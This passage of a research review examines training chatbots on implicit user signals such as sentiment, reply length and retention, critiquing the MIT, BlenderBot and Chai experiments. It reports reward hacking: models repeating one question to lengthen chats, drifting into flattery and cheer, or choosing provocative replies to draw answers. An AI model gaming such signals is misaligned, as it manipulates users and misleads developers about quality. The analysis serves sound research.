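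The test used a modified version of Batch Constrained Q-learning. The original method was designed for continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever, and includes a small learned adjustment to each action. The group left out this adjustment because it has no obvious equivalent for words, but concedes that it may be essential. In the pole-balancing game, the modified method did at least as well as plain Q-learning and imitation, and Way Off-Policy learning did better than all three.

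### Reranking

Developers can use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In *reranking*, also called best-of-N, the prior model writes N complete candidate replies, the reward model scores each one, and the system sends the reply with the highest score. The model has to generate N times as much text per turn, but reranking avoids Q-learning's chain of updates, which base estimates on other estimates, and developers can undo it by switching it off.

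Reranking depends only on the order of the scores. In the example above, reply C is chosen whenever it is among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 3.9% for N = 4 and 18.2% for N = 20. These figures are the same whether the reward model scores C at 4 or at 10. Reranking therefore caps how often a rare, overrated reply can appear, but it does little to limit common ones. If the reward model wrongly scores B highest, users see B 86% of the time with only four candidates.

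The usual measure of how far reranking moves a chatbot from its prior model is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, we rank all the replies the prior model could write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Choosing the best of N multiplies the probability of a reply at rank u by N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of that factor, averaged over the winning replies, is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 2.05 for N = 20. This distance grows slowly with N, so even with 20 candidates the chatbot stays fairly close to its prior model.

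The derivation assumes that there are very many possible replies, each improbable, and that no two have the same score. Otherwise the formula overestimates the distance, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound. With only the three replies of the example, the true distance is 0.48 nats for N = 4 and 1.13 for N = 20. If a model always writes the same reply, reranking changes nothing, but the formula's value still grows with N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a better estimate that accounts for how probable the chosen reply was before reranking.

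The formula also covers only one reply. The distances add up over a conversation, so ten replies, each chosen from four candidates, can put the chatbot up to 6.4 nats from its prior. The formula measures how much the chatbot has changed, not how much harm a faulty reward model has done.

### Replacing the maximum

Reranking with a reward model scores a reply by how well the logged conversations turned out, on average, after similar replies. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) calls this single-step learning and gives an example of what it misses. Suppose most sentences that begin "The movie wasn't" are complaints, but the most enthusiastic sentences in the data begin that way too. A single-step method avoids the opening because its average outcome is poor. Q-learning can find it because it scores an opening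 by its best continuation.

Implicit language Q-learning is designed to keep that advantage without relying on value estimates for unseen tokens. It trains a second quantity, V(s), the value of a conversation, and uses it in place of the maximum. V is an *expectile* of the Q-values of tokens that occur in the log. An expectile is like an average, except that the training penalises errors on one side more heavily. If three equally common continuations have values of 1, 2 and 4, their average is 2.3 and their maximum is 4. If the training penalises estimates that are too low nine times as heavily as those that are too high, the expectile is about 3.5, closer to the maximum than to the average.

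Another term in the training loss lowers the Q-values of tokens missing from the log. To write a reply, the method multiplies the probabilities of a language model trained on the log by exp(β(Q − V)). The result has the same form as the solution to the KL objective, with β in place of 1/c.

Snell and colleagues tested implicit language Q-learning in a game where one model asks another about a hidden picture. The asking model lost a point for every turn in which the picture was still unclear, and two more whenever the answer was "yes" or "no". Implicit language Q-learning scored −5.57, single-step learning −5.91, and plain imitation of the log −10.85. Their adaptation of the MIT group's Ψ-learning scored −10.05, barely better than imitation.

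The older method did poorly, but researchers proposing a competing method had adapted it, and the other player was simulated. In the same experiments, the newer method, implicit language Q-learning, was not always worth the extra training time. It took twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, yet without the penalty for yes-or-no answers it scored −5.21 against −5.25 for imitation, because the logged conversations were already close to the best possible.

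In another experiment in the paper, closer to learning from approval, the researchers trained models on 4 million Reddit comments to write replies that would earn upvotes. Upvotes are explicit ratings, but the result bears on implicit signals as well. A classifier that predicts upvotes gave the trained model an almost perfect 9.83 out of 10, against 4.87 for imitation. But the trained model's comments were also more toxic. On a separate scale, where 0 means harmless and −5 moderately toxic, they averaged −5.00, against −3.51 for imitation. Their toxicity scores did not vary at all, which suggests that the model may have settled on a narrow type of comment that the classifier scored highly.

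### Filling gaps in the log

Even a good algorithm can only combine what the log contains. If nobody in the log ever calmed an angry user, the algorithm has no example of it to learn from. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds conversations that never took place, on the grounds that a language model can judge a turn more easily after seeing how the other person responded.

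A large language model reads a finished conversation, picks out a weak turn and rewrites it. A second model, fine-tuned on the log, then writes both sides of the rest of the conversation. A language model estimates the reward for the invented ending, and implicit language Q-learning trains on the real and invented conversations together. This method enlarged the researchers' logs to five times their original size. The researchers found that off-the-shelf models made the invented user too agreeable, so they also trained a version on the least successful quarter of the log to play difficult users.

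They tried this on about a thousand conversations in which one person asks another to donate up to two dollars to a children's charity. The trained model raised an average of 85 cents from simulated donors, compared with 64 cents for the best alternative. With 15 real people, the averages were 57 and 52 cents, a difference far too small to be meaningful given the standard deviation of 75 cents.

Most of the implicit signals in the enlarged log come from user reactions simulated by a model. If real users react differently, the training provides no way to detect the difference. Hong and colleagues also mention that the method needs a clear reward for the language model to estimate. A donation provides one, but casual conversation usually doesn't.

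### Pairs and single labels

Much recent training on preferences has dropped Q-learning altogether. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors published in 2023, starts from the solution derived above and turns it round:

r(a) = c · ln(π(a)/p(a)) + c · ln Z

The difference in reward between two replies to the same conversation then depends only on π and p, because the Z terms cancel. A developer who knows which reply people prefer can therefore adjust the policy directly until that reply's probability has risen more than the other's, relative to the prior model. This requires no separate reward model, though it still relies on the KL penalty.

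Pairs of replies to compare are hard to find in a log, because it normally contains only one reply to each message. The regenerate button supplies some, if the developer assumes that the user preferred the replacement to the original. Otherwise the developer has to compare different conversations or have a model write the missing alternative. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, argue that comparing whole conversations produces contradictory training signals. Two good doctors may ask the same questions in a different order, so a question that looks right in one log entry looks wrong in another. They add that a pair shows only which reply is better, so by itself it cannot distinguish a good reply from an excellent one.

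Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a yes-or-no label for each reply, so it is a more natural fit for the labels Pang's team and Chai extracted from their logs. However, it also trains the model on any mistakes in those labels.

### Multi-turn methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on whole conversations mostly tries to break the long problem into a series of short ones. Wei and colleagues, at Alibaba, used 2,000 logged conversations between pharmacists and patients. For every turn, a language model read the rest of the conversation and listed what the pharmacist later found out. The model being trained scored 1 for a question aimed at something on the list, 0.5 for one that was only relevant, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if it asked a question when it should have stopped, or stopped when it should have asked.

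The researchers then used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model write a group of replies, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They report that a model with 7 billion parameters more than tripled its rate of precisely aimed questions and ended conversations at the right point over 92% of the time. They also report that, in the company's own evaluation, a live medical service using the method had higher success rates than human experts.

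This reward is based on what a professional chose to do next, so it doesn't use the patient's mood to measure quality. A model could still exploit it, however. Pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine, so a model could earn points by asking about it whatever the complaint. The team had to keep such routine items off the lists for this reason.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also cuts logged exchanges into pieces, but for programming. The model receives a partial exchange and writes only the next version of the code. This improved one model by up to 9 percentage points on a programming test and matched methods that had to generate entire exchanges during training. Programming is a much easier case than conversation because a computer can run and check a new answer, while a log can't show how a user would have reacted to a different reply.

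*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Meta, describes the method closest to company practice. A company deploys a model, collects conversations for some days or weeks, retrains on them and deploys again. In each round, the method fits Q to the total reward observed after each logged reply. It then uses Q as the reward model for GRPO, which therefore rewards each reply for its expected effect on the rest of the conversation.

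Jiang and colleagues do not take a maximum over unseen replies when fitting Q, because repeated improvement on the same log soon leads the policy to choose replies for which the log has no evidence. They improve the policy once, then collect new conversations. The method still depends on variety in the log, and they warn that if the deployed model nearly always writes the same reply, Q will be reliable for that reply and little else.

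The method was tested in six negotiation games against a simulated opponent, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. It did best in five, though in one of them it barely beat a method that looked only at the current turn (0.55 against 0.54). In the sixth, where campers divide food, water and firewood, it scored 0.45, while a multi-turn version of KTO scored 0.54. The games have a definite result and the opponent never gets bored, so the experiments provide little evidence about open conversation.

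Collecting new data in each round can also correct errors that a fixed log can't. If Q overrates a reply, the next deployment will reveal the error, but only after real users have received that reply. New data will also correct only errors in predicting the signal. If users reliably respond to flattery with longer conversations, and the signal is conversation length, each round of data will still favour flattery.

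## The MIT experiments of 2019 and 2020

Jaques and colleagues tested their method with live users in 2019 and again in 2020. Both times, users preferred models trained with the KL penalty to models trained by other offline methods, but they rated the prior model, which had not been trained on user signals, highest of all.

The models were small recurrent networks, and none was good at conversation. The 2020 prior model averaged 2.65 out of 7 for quality. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how a modern assistant would respond to the same training, but the experiments can still show whether people's reactions and their ratings were correlated.

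### How the tests worked

To build a log of conversations, the group trained more than 40 chatbots and put them on a website where people could talk to them about anything. The chatbots differed in architecture and training text, and some were also trained to track sentiment or topic.

The log held 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies in 2019 and 46,061 by 2020. The group removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid input from the 2020 log, which left 45,179 pairs. This filtering probably removed some of the clearest evidence that users were annoyed.

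The chat window showed users the sentiment that DeepMoji had detected in their messages, and some may have adjusted what they wrote to influence the display.

For the tests, the group recruited new people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In 2019, 90 workers gave 718 ratings, each after at least three turns of conversation. In 2020, 80 workers gave 600 ratings, each after at least six turns. Workers scored every chatbot from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether its replies had to do with what the worker had written) and empathy. The five scores total between 5 and 35.

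The group also chose which version of each model the workers would talk to. In 2020 it chatted with three versions from different points in training and kept the one it liked best. This choice was subjective, but if it made any difference it should have helped the trained models, so it can't explain why the prior model won.

### The 2020 comparison

The table shows six models from the 2020 test. The five trained models all used the combined reward. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

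| Model | Quality | Diversity | Total | Votes | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior model | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Adapted Batch Constrained Q-learning | 1.80 | 3.22 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic estimates | 1.53 | 1.60 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
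| Plain Q-learning | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

*Votes* are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks workers made during the conversation. *Human reward* is the group's name for the sentiment and laughter in the workers' own messages. Both are z-scores. Each column adds up to roughly zero, so the scores evidently compare the models in the table with one another.

Jaques and colleagues compared the models using an analysis of variance, which tests whether differences between averages are larger than chance would produce. The two models with the KL penalty, which they call KL-control models, scored significantly higher than the other three trained models (p < 0.005).

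The test did not include the prior model, but we can make a rough comparison from the published intervals. The better KL-control model scored 2.0 points above its closest rival, adapted Batch Constrained Q-learning, and 3.9 points below the prior model. The margins of error are about 2.0 and 2.5 points respectively, if we treat the ratings of different chatbots as independent. The evidence that training made the model worse is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that the model beat its closest rival.

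The Ψ-learning model scored nearly five points below the prior model in the ratings, and the votes also favoured the prior model. Yet as measured by the human reward, the Ψ-learning model drew the most positive reactions of all six models.

The group gives no margin of error for the human reward, and the gap between 0.25 and −0.04 is only 0.29 standard deviations. Each model had 40 conversations, containing at least 240 messages in total. If the standard deviation is for single messages, the standard error of the gap is about 0.09 and the gap is probably real. If it is for whole conversations, the standard error is about 0.22 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

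Jaques and colleagues write that their rewards "proved insufficient to achieve higher human quality ratings", at least with the data they had. In the abstract of the paper, which was published at a language-processing conference in November 2020, they are more optimistic, calling the method "viable for improving any existing generative dialog model". The ratings don't support that claim, unless improving a model means increasing whatever the reward measures.

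### The second set of experiments

An appendix to the 2020 paper presents a second set of experiments, which started from a different prior model with extra training on sentiment and meaning. The group says these experiments replicate the main results.

The ratings in the appendix match those in the 2019 paper almost digit for digit, including an arithmetic mistake. The five scores for plain Q-learning add up to 10.92, but both papers print a total of 11.91. Ratings from new people would not reproduce that mistake, so the appendix evidently reports the 2019 experiment with a row added for the prior model, which means there were two experiments rather than three.

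The added row matters because the 2019 tables had no score for the prior model. A footnote in the 2019 paper acknowledged only that the trained models' quality ratings were no higher than the prior model's. The appendix gives the prior model a total of 18.59, compared with 13.98 and 14.67 for the KL-control models and about 11 for the other offline methods.

*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* reports similar total scores for models of the same two designs, 18.2 with extra training and 17.4 without it. All four published totals for these designs, from 16.0 to 18.6, are higher than 15.5, the best total for any model trained on a reward in either year.

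The appendix can't count as a replication of the 2020 experiment, but the 2020 experiment is a partial replication of the 2019 one, by the same group. It confirmed that the KL penalty helps and that the prior model is still better. But when both methods had the penalty, Q-learning did better than Ψ-learning, the reverse of the 2019 result.

The 2020 text also attributes a modest improvement in fluency to pessimistic estimates, in a sentence that seems to be left over from 2019. Fluency rose from 2.36 to 2.46 in the 2019 figures but fell from 2.85 to 2.15 in the 2020 figures.

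### Why training lowered the ratings

Jaques and colleagues offer three connected explanations. The trained models repeated themselves more than the prior model did. The log was small, so the models may have settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. And the rewards probably did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

Repetition played a part. The biggest loss was in diversity, where the better KL-control model scored 1.4 points below the prior model, a little over a third of the total loss. Without the diversity score, the prior model still leads by 12.0 to 9.5, although repetition may also have made the chatbot seem less fluent and empathetic.

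However, the combined reward put 30% of its weight on avoiding repetition, so the lack of such a reward can't explain why the models repeated themselves. The group also trained a model only to avoid repetition. Its diversity score was 2.95, far below the prior model's 4.05 and slightly below the 3.05 of a model trained on user laughter. The training seems to have made the models more repetitive even when they were rewarded for avoiding repetition.

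The results show no sign that more data helped. The log tripled in size between the two experiments, but the gap between the prior model and the best KL-control model stayed almost the same (3.92 points in 2019 and 3.85 in 2020). This is only a rough comparison, because the group also changed the reward and the prior model.

It is also unclear whether a more complete reward would have helped. In 2020 the group trained eight models by Ψ-learning with the KL penalty, each on a single signal, and all eight scored higher than the model trained the same way on the combined reward. Different people may have rated the single-signal models and the combined-reward model, since 600 ratings is exactly what two groups of 40 workers would give if one rated seven chatbots and the other eight. In 2019, by contrast, only two of the eight single-signal models beat the combined-reward model.

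A control run with the reward always set to zero would have helped to separate these explanations. The exact solution to the KL objective would then be the prior model itself, so any drop in ratings would come from the training procedure and not from the signals. Training on rewards shuffled at random among the replies would be another useful check. The 2020 comparison includes neither, so we can't tell how much of the drop in ratings came from training on users' reactions.

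### User sentiment against votes

Jaques and colleagues also claim that implicit signals are better to train on than votes. The single-signal models allow a direct test of this, because one of them learned only from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in the log.

| Trained on | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
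| User laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Questions asked by the chatbot | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 ± 1.75 | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 ± 1.44 | – |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 ± 1.63 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 | – |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| Word overlap | – | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Sentiment of the chatbot's reply | – | 12.05 ± 1.91 |

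In 2019 user sentiment beat votes by 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than it looks, because sentiment was the best of seven alternatives to votes, and the top result among seven often owes something to luck. Laughter did no better than votes, and similarity in meaning did slightly worse.

In 2020, the model trained on user sentiment no longer had a clear lead over the one trained on votes. The group writes that user sentiment produced the highest-quality model, and it did score 2.60 for quality, against 2.53 for the vote-trained model. But each score has a margin of about 0.5, and the vote-trained model had a slightly higher total. Only two models had higher totals than the vote-trained one. The top model learned to avoid repeating itself, which is a property of the chatbot's own text, not a user reaction. The second learned to overlap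 with the user's words.

Combining the two years' results, with more weight on the more precise one, puts user sentiment about 1.5 points ahead of votes, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The data are therefore consistent with either a moderate advantage for sentiment or no advantage.

The experiments do support the more modest claim that user sentiment worked about as well as votes, without requiring anyone to press a button. The comparison also somewhat favoured votes, because the group had told its users to vote on replies. A vote-trained model would have even less to learn from on a product where people vote less often. The 2020 model trained on votes did not attract more votes than the others, which suggests that it learned little directly from the votes.

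### Which measure tracked the ratings

Votes may be too rare to train on but still useful for comparing finished models. The tables from both years contain enough data to check this by correlating each model's votes and human reward with its total rating. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated. The 2019 figures below use the corrected total for plain Q-learning.

| Models compared | Votes and rating | Human reward and rating |
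|---|---|---|
| 2020, prior model and five methods | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 2020, eight single signals | 0.70 | −0.23 |
| 2019, prior model and five methods | 0.93 | −0.48 |
| 2019, eight single signals | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Votes tracked the ratings well in every comparison. The human reward did so in only one, among models whose human reward differed by no more than 0.05. These figures are rough because each comparison covered only six or eight models, and some agreement between votes and ratings is to be expected because the same workers gave both. But those workers also wrote the messages used to calculate the human reward, and that reward did not reliably agree with their ratings.

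In 2020, the model trained to sound positive in its own replies had the highest human reward of the eight single-signal models, including the one trained on user sentiment. But it also had the lowest total and the lowest scores for quality, diversity and relatedness. People probably answered its cheerful messages cheerfully, as they would with a stranger, even though they rated it poorly.

The group had found a stronger relationship than this before it trained on these signals. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, it compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst. Users wrote more and sounded happier in the better conversations, and many left soon after expressing negative sentiment. User sentiment also correlated with ratings more strongly than the standard automatic measures of the time did. The paper advises anyone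 who optimises its measures directly to take precautions, such as scoring the chatbot's conversations with an outside model instead of the chatbot itself.

### What the chatbots learned to say

The plain Q-learning model constantly produced garbled questions and had the lowest diversity score of any model in 2020, at 1.15 out of 7. Its reply to the greeting "hey, what's up?" began with a question about where the user had got something, followed by a remark that it sounded exciting, and ended in fragments such as "how do you work for you". Its human reward was still slightly higher than the prior model's.

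The KL-control models wrote recognisable English. One answered the same greeting with "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best". The user thanked it and called it sweet, and the model replied, twice in one sentence, that it was "so excited". Jaques and colleagues give this exchange as an example of plausible language that draws positive feedback. It also shows the politeness problem, since most people would thank a stranger who wished them well.

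After training, the group noticed that the models had become more polite, cheerful and supportive in general. It then drew up lists of phrases to measure the change. The lists included compliments such as "you are beautiful" and "you're the best", and supportive phrases such as "you're not alone", "that's a good idea" and "you're right". Models trained to make users laugh were "extremely supportive and cheerful" compared with the others.

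The group presents this as a welcome result, and for casual chat it may be, but counting phrases can't show whether the user was right or the idea was good. The ratings also suggest that the warmth came with drawbacks. In 2019 the laughter-trained model ranked second of the eight single-signal models for empathy but last for diversity and relatedness, meaning that its replies were rated the least varied and the least related to what the user had written.

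Training a model to elicit a user reaction did not always produce more of that reaction. In the 2019 experiment, another model drew longer messages from users than the one trained to do so.

### How much the method achieved

The best argument for the method is that it lets developers control how a model behaves. With a modest-sized log and about half an hour of training, the group made a model noticeably more positive, and the change carried over to conversations with new people. Jaques and colleagues argue that developers may reasonably want a chatbot to be polite and appropriate even if some users then find its conversation worse. The KL penalty also kept offline Q-learning from producing nonsense, as it did without the penalty.

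The ratings are also weaker evidence against training on user signals than the main comparison suggests, because user sentiment and laughter made up only 20% of the combined 2020 reward. The 2020 model trained on user sentiment alone scored 1.6 points below the prior model, with a margin of error of about 3.0, so it may have been just as good. The raters were all paid workers who had only short conversations with the chatbots and had no reason to care whether they would enjoy talking to one for a month.

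None of the models trained on user reactions had a higher total than the prior model in either year. In 2019 the sentiment-trained model scored 3.2 points below it, more than the margin of error of about 2.3. A developer who looked only at users' reactions in the 2020 comparison would have released the Ψ-learning model, even though leaving the prior model unchanged would have been better for conversation quality.

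Later work from the same laboratory had similar results. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), 100 crowdworkers chatted with models trained in several ways. The offline method from the earlier 2019 study ranked last of six, with a total of 11.17 on four 7-point scales, compared with 14.27 for the prior model. The paper shares four authors with the earlier study and cites it as evidence that optimising a single measure can push ratings below those of the prior model.

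Saleh and colleagues' new method scored 14.49. It learned from conversations between a model and a copy of itself, with rewards for properties of the text such as low toxicity, so it used no user reactions. Its lead over the prior model was only 0.22 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Saleh and colleagues also note that people had longer conversations with it, and take this as a sign of interest.

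Another of their results casts doubt on that reading. They trained ten models, each on a single reward, and the one with the longest conversations, at 12.98 on their measure of chat length, had the lowest rating. It had been trained with a simpler algorithm to maximise a reward for asking questions, and it learned to do so by repeating the same question.

No independent group appears to have repeated the MIT tests with live users. The MIT researchers published their code but not the logged conversations, because these contained users' names, ages and locations. Other researchers would therefore have to collect new conversations before training the same models.

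Researchers elsewhere took up the general idea of offline training instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, lists the 2019 study among its dialogue applications. Snell and colleagues argue that dialogue is an ideal use for offline training, partly because a realistic simulated user may be too hard to build.

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) reports that offline methods clearly outperformed ordinary training on several datasets, without making training unstable. But it scored replies by how close their meaning was to what a person had written at the same point in the conversation. The results therefore support offline training as a technique but provide no evidence about learning from users' reactions.

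## Social chatbots trained for reply length, sentiment and retention

The MIT group had small models, a log of about 46,000 exchanges and paid raters. Two teams have since worked with millions of messages from people who chose to talk to a chatbot. Pang and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, used conversations from August 2022 to January 2023 with BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues published experiments on users of Chai's companion app. The two chatbots had about 3 billion and 6 billion parameters respectively, so they were far weaker than the assistants of 2026.

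Both teams left the chatbot unchanged and used a reward model to rerank its candidate replies. Pang's team judged the results by asking outside readers which replies were better, while Chai measured how long its users stayed and whether they came back.

### Replies chosen to get a reaction

Pang and his co-authors reranked 20 candidate replies for each test conversation, using one implicit signal at a time. Five crowdworkers then read the conversation so far and compared the top-ranked reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one, picking the more "sensible, engaging, and friendly" of the two or declaring a tie. The result of each comparison was decided by majority vote.

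The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the reranked reply won, minus the percentage it lost. The last two columns give the share of replies that GPT-3.5 classified as controversial or unfriendly.

| Reply chosen for | Win rate | Reported significance | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Its probability under BlenderBot | +3.0 | not significant | 16.0% | 7.0% |
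| Any answer from the user | −1.0 | not significant | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 | p < 0.05 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 5 words | +5.0 | not significant | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| A neutral or positive answer, at least 5 words | +8.5 | p < 0.1 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| A positive answer, at least 5 words | +6.5 | not significant | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful answer, at least 5 words | +9.5 | p < 0.05 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

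Long and joyful user answers were the most successful targets. The chatbot messages chosen for joy were slightly shorter than the ordinary ones (19.4 against 19.7 on the paper's length measure), so readers did not simply prefer longer messages.

The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. A two-sided test on the published verdicts gives a p-value just under 0.05 for long answers and about 0.09 for joy. A one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, would put both below 0.05. Pang and his co-authors also collected a second hundred comparisons only for the signals that had done well in the first hundred, which biases those signals' win rates slightly upwards.

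Part of the gain may have come from reranking itself. When readers compared the new replies with BlenderBot's most probable replies, the lead fell to 7.5 points for long answers and 4 points for joy. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance. The experiment therefore supports a modest benefit from these two signals, but it can't show which is better.

Reranking replies by their predicted chance of getting an answer did not help, perhaps because there was little room to improve. The classifier already gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, and reranking raised this to 0.999. When nearly every candidate scores close to 1, small errors in the classifier can determine which one is chosen.

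### Provocation and cheerfulness

Reranking for any answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, while reranking for joy halved it to 8.5%. Unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5% with reranking for either any answer or the 20-word target, and fell to 6% with reranking for joy. Pang and his co-authors suggest that the reranked chatbot provokes or antagonises people, who then feel they have to respond.

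This guess is plausible, but no user received the reranked replies, so the team could not observe whether they provoked anyone. If the guess is right, users in the original log should have answered BlenderBot's controversial messages more often than its other messages on the same subjects. The paper does not report this comparison, which would be a partial test.

The three sentiment targets also required at least five words, so we can compare them with the five-word target alone. Also requiring a neutral or positive answer from the user lowered the share of controversial chatbot replies from 19% to 13%, and requiring joy lowered it to 8.5%. Unfriendly replies fell from 9.5% to 6% in both cases. Developers who want users to write more can therefore avoid some of these replies by also taking the sentiment of users' answers into account.

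Each percentage comes from 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is a difference of seven replies and could easily be due to chance. If we treat the sets of replies as independent, the rise in controversial replies to 24.5% is borderline significant (p of about 0.06), while the evidence for the fall to 8.5% is fairly strong (p of about 0.01). The 16-point gap between the "any answer" and joy targets is much too large to be due to chance.

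The researchers report that GPT-3.5 agreed with them on these labels more than 90% of the time. This is not very reassuring for rare behaviour, since a judge that called every reply friendly would label 91% of BlenderBot's ordinary replies correctly. GPT-3.5 did much worse at choosing the better of two replies, the job the team had first wanted it for. It matched the researchers' verdict in 64.5% of comparisons and chose the opposite reply in 14%. Crowdworkers matched the researchers' verdict in 86% and chose the opposite reply in 6.5%, so the team relied on them for the win rates.

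Most signals also made the chatbot ask for information more often. It did so in 32.5% of its ordinary replies and 60% of replies chosen to elicit neutral or positive answers. Off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8%, both with that target and when replies were chosen to elicit joy. GPT-3.5 labelled 22.5% of the replies chosen for joy insincere, compared with 20% of the ordinary ones.

Making a chatbot less controversial does not always make it better. Pang and his co-authors warn that avoiding controversy could keep people from discussing serious matters, such as their anger about an injustice or something bad that has happened to them. The earlier funeral example shows the same weakness.

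The researchers also removed the reranked replies that GPT-3.5 had labelled off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, and recalculated the results. The lead over ordinary BlenderBot grew from 12 to about 16 points for long answers and from 9.5 to about 17 points for joy. They take this as a reason to combine implicit signals with safeguards. That advice is sensible, but the comparison is uneven because they didn't remove bad replies from ordinary BlenderBot's results as well.

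A larger problem is that readers judged individual messages from other people's conversations. A teasing remark or an extra question may seem lively once but become tiresome by the tenth message. Readers were also told to prefer friendly replies, which favoured joy as a target over targets that encourage confrontation. The study shows that some signals can help a system pick a better next message, but it doesn't show whether people would enjoy a whole conversation more.

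### Chai's tests on its own users

Chai could test whole conversations because it ran an app with many users. Its chatbot was GPT-J, an open model that the company had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Irvine and his co-authors found that training on ordinary conversational data made the replies bland. A much smaller reward model, usually with 124 million parameters, reranked four candidate replies to each message.

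Chai randomly assigned users to this system or to the same chatbot without a reward model. Most tests lasted about twelve hours and measured the average number of user messages per conversation. For promising reward models, the company followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for 30 days to measure *retention*, the share of users still using a product a given number of days after their first visit.

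One 30-day test compared three labels for a good reply. The figures are changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| Reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| Does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Continues and does not regenerate | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

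The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Irvine and his co-authors do not explain why. Perhaps the regeneration label was better at removing replies that discouraged people from using the app, while the continuation label also favoured replies that only prolonged the current conversation. If the ± figures are standard errors, the difference in retention between these two labels is about twice its standard error. The combined label's advantage over the regeneration label is small enough to be due to chance.

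Chai's results match Pang's in that keeping the user talking was the worst target when judged by another measure (readers' preferences in one study, retention in the other). Pang and his co-authors criticise Chai's approach directly, arguing that engagement measures have harmful effects that other signals can reduce. But Chai did not report how often its chatbot was unfriendly or controversial, so we can't tell from its paper whether provocation explains the longer conversations.

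The retention figures are also relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would normally still be chatting on day 30, a 30% increase means 130 would be. Irvine and his co-authors do not publish the actual rates, so readers can't tell how many more users stayed because of the reward model.

### How the effect grew with data

Chai trained versions of the continuation model on between 62,000 and 24 million logged replies. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. With the full 24 million, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model. Of that gain, 14 points came from changes to the reward model's settings, mainly including more of the conversation in its input. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points.

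More data made the chatbot better at keeping people talking, and the trend had not levelled off, so a company with more users could expect further gains. But the training label was itself based on conversation length, and the experiment did not separately measure whether the conversations got better.

The abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer, but no test in the body shows such a gain. The largest continuation result, with 12 million training examples, is 50.9%. Another test found that choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. Compounding these two gains gives about 71%, so the 70% figure may combine results from separate experiments. The published text is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of several numbers and a note from one author to another about a missing explanation.

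Response delays and message limits affect conversation length, as well as the chatbot's replies. An artificial delay of one second made conversations 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. Chai limited users who did not pay to 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths has a spike at exactly 70.

Irvine and his co-authors counted only conversations with up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones can dominate an average. On 25 October 2022 the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1%, or roughly 530, had more than 5,000. With the 100-message limit, a conversation that grew from 90 messages to 110 would drop out and could lower the average.

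This cutoff is a reasonable way to get a stable average, and it probably understates the reward model's effect on length. But it also excludes the people who use the chatbot most, whom a researcher worried about excessive use would want to look at first.

### When good means engaging

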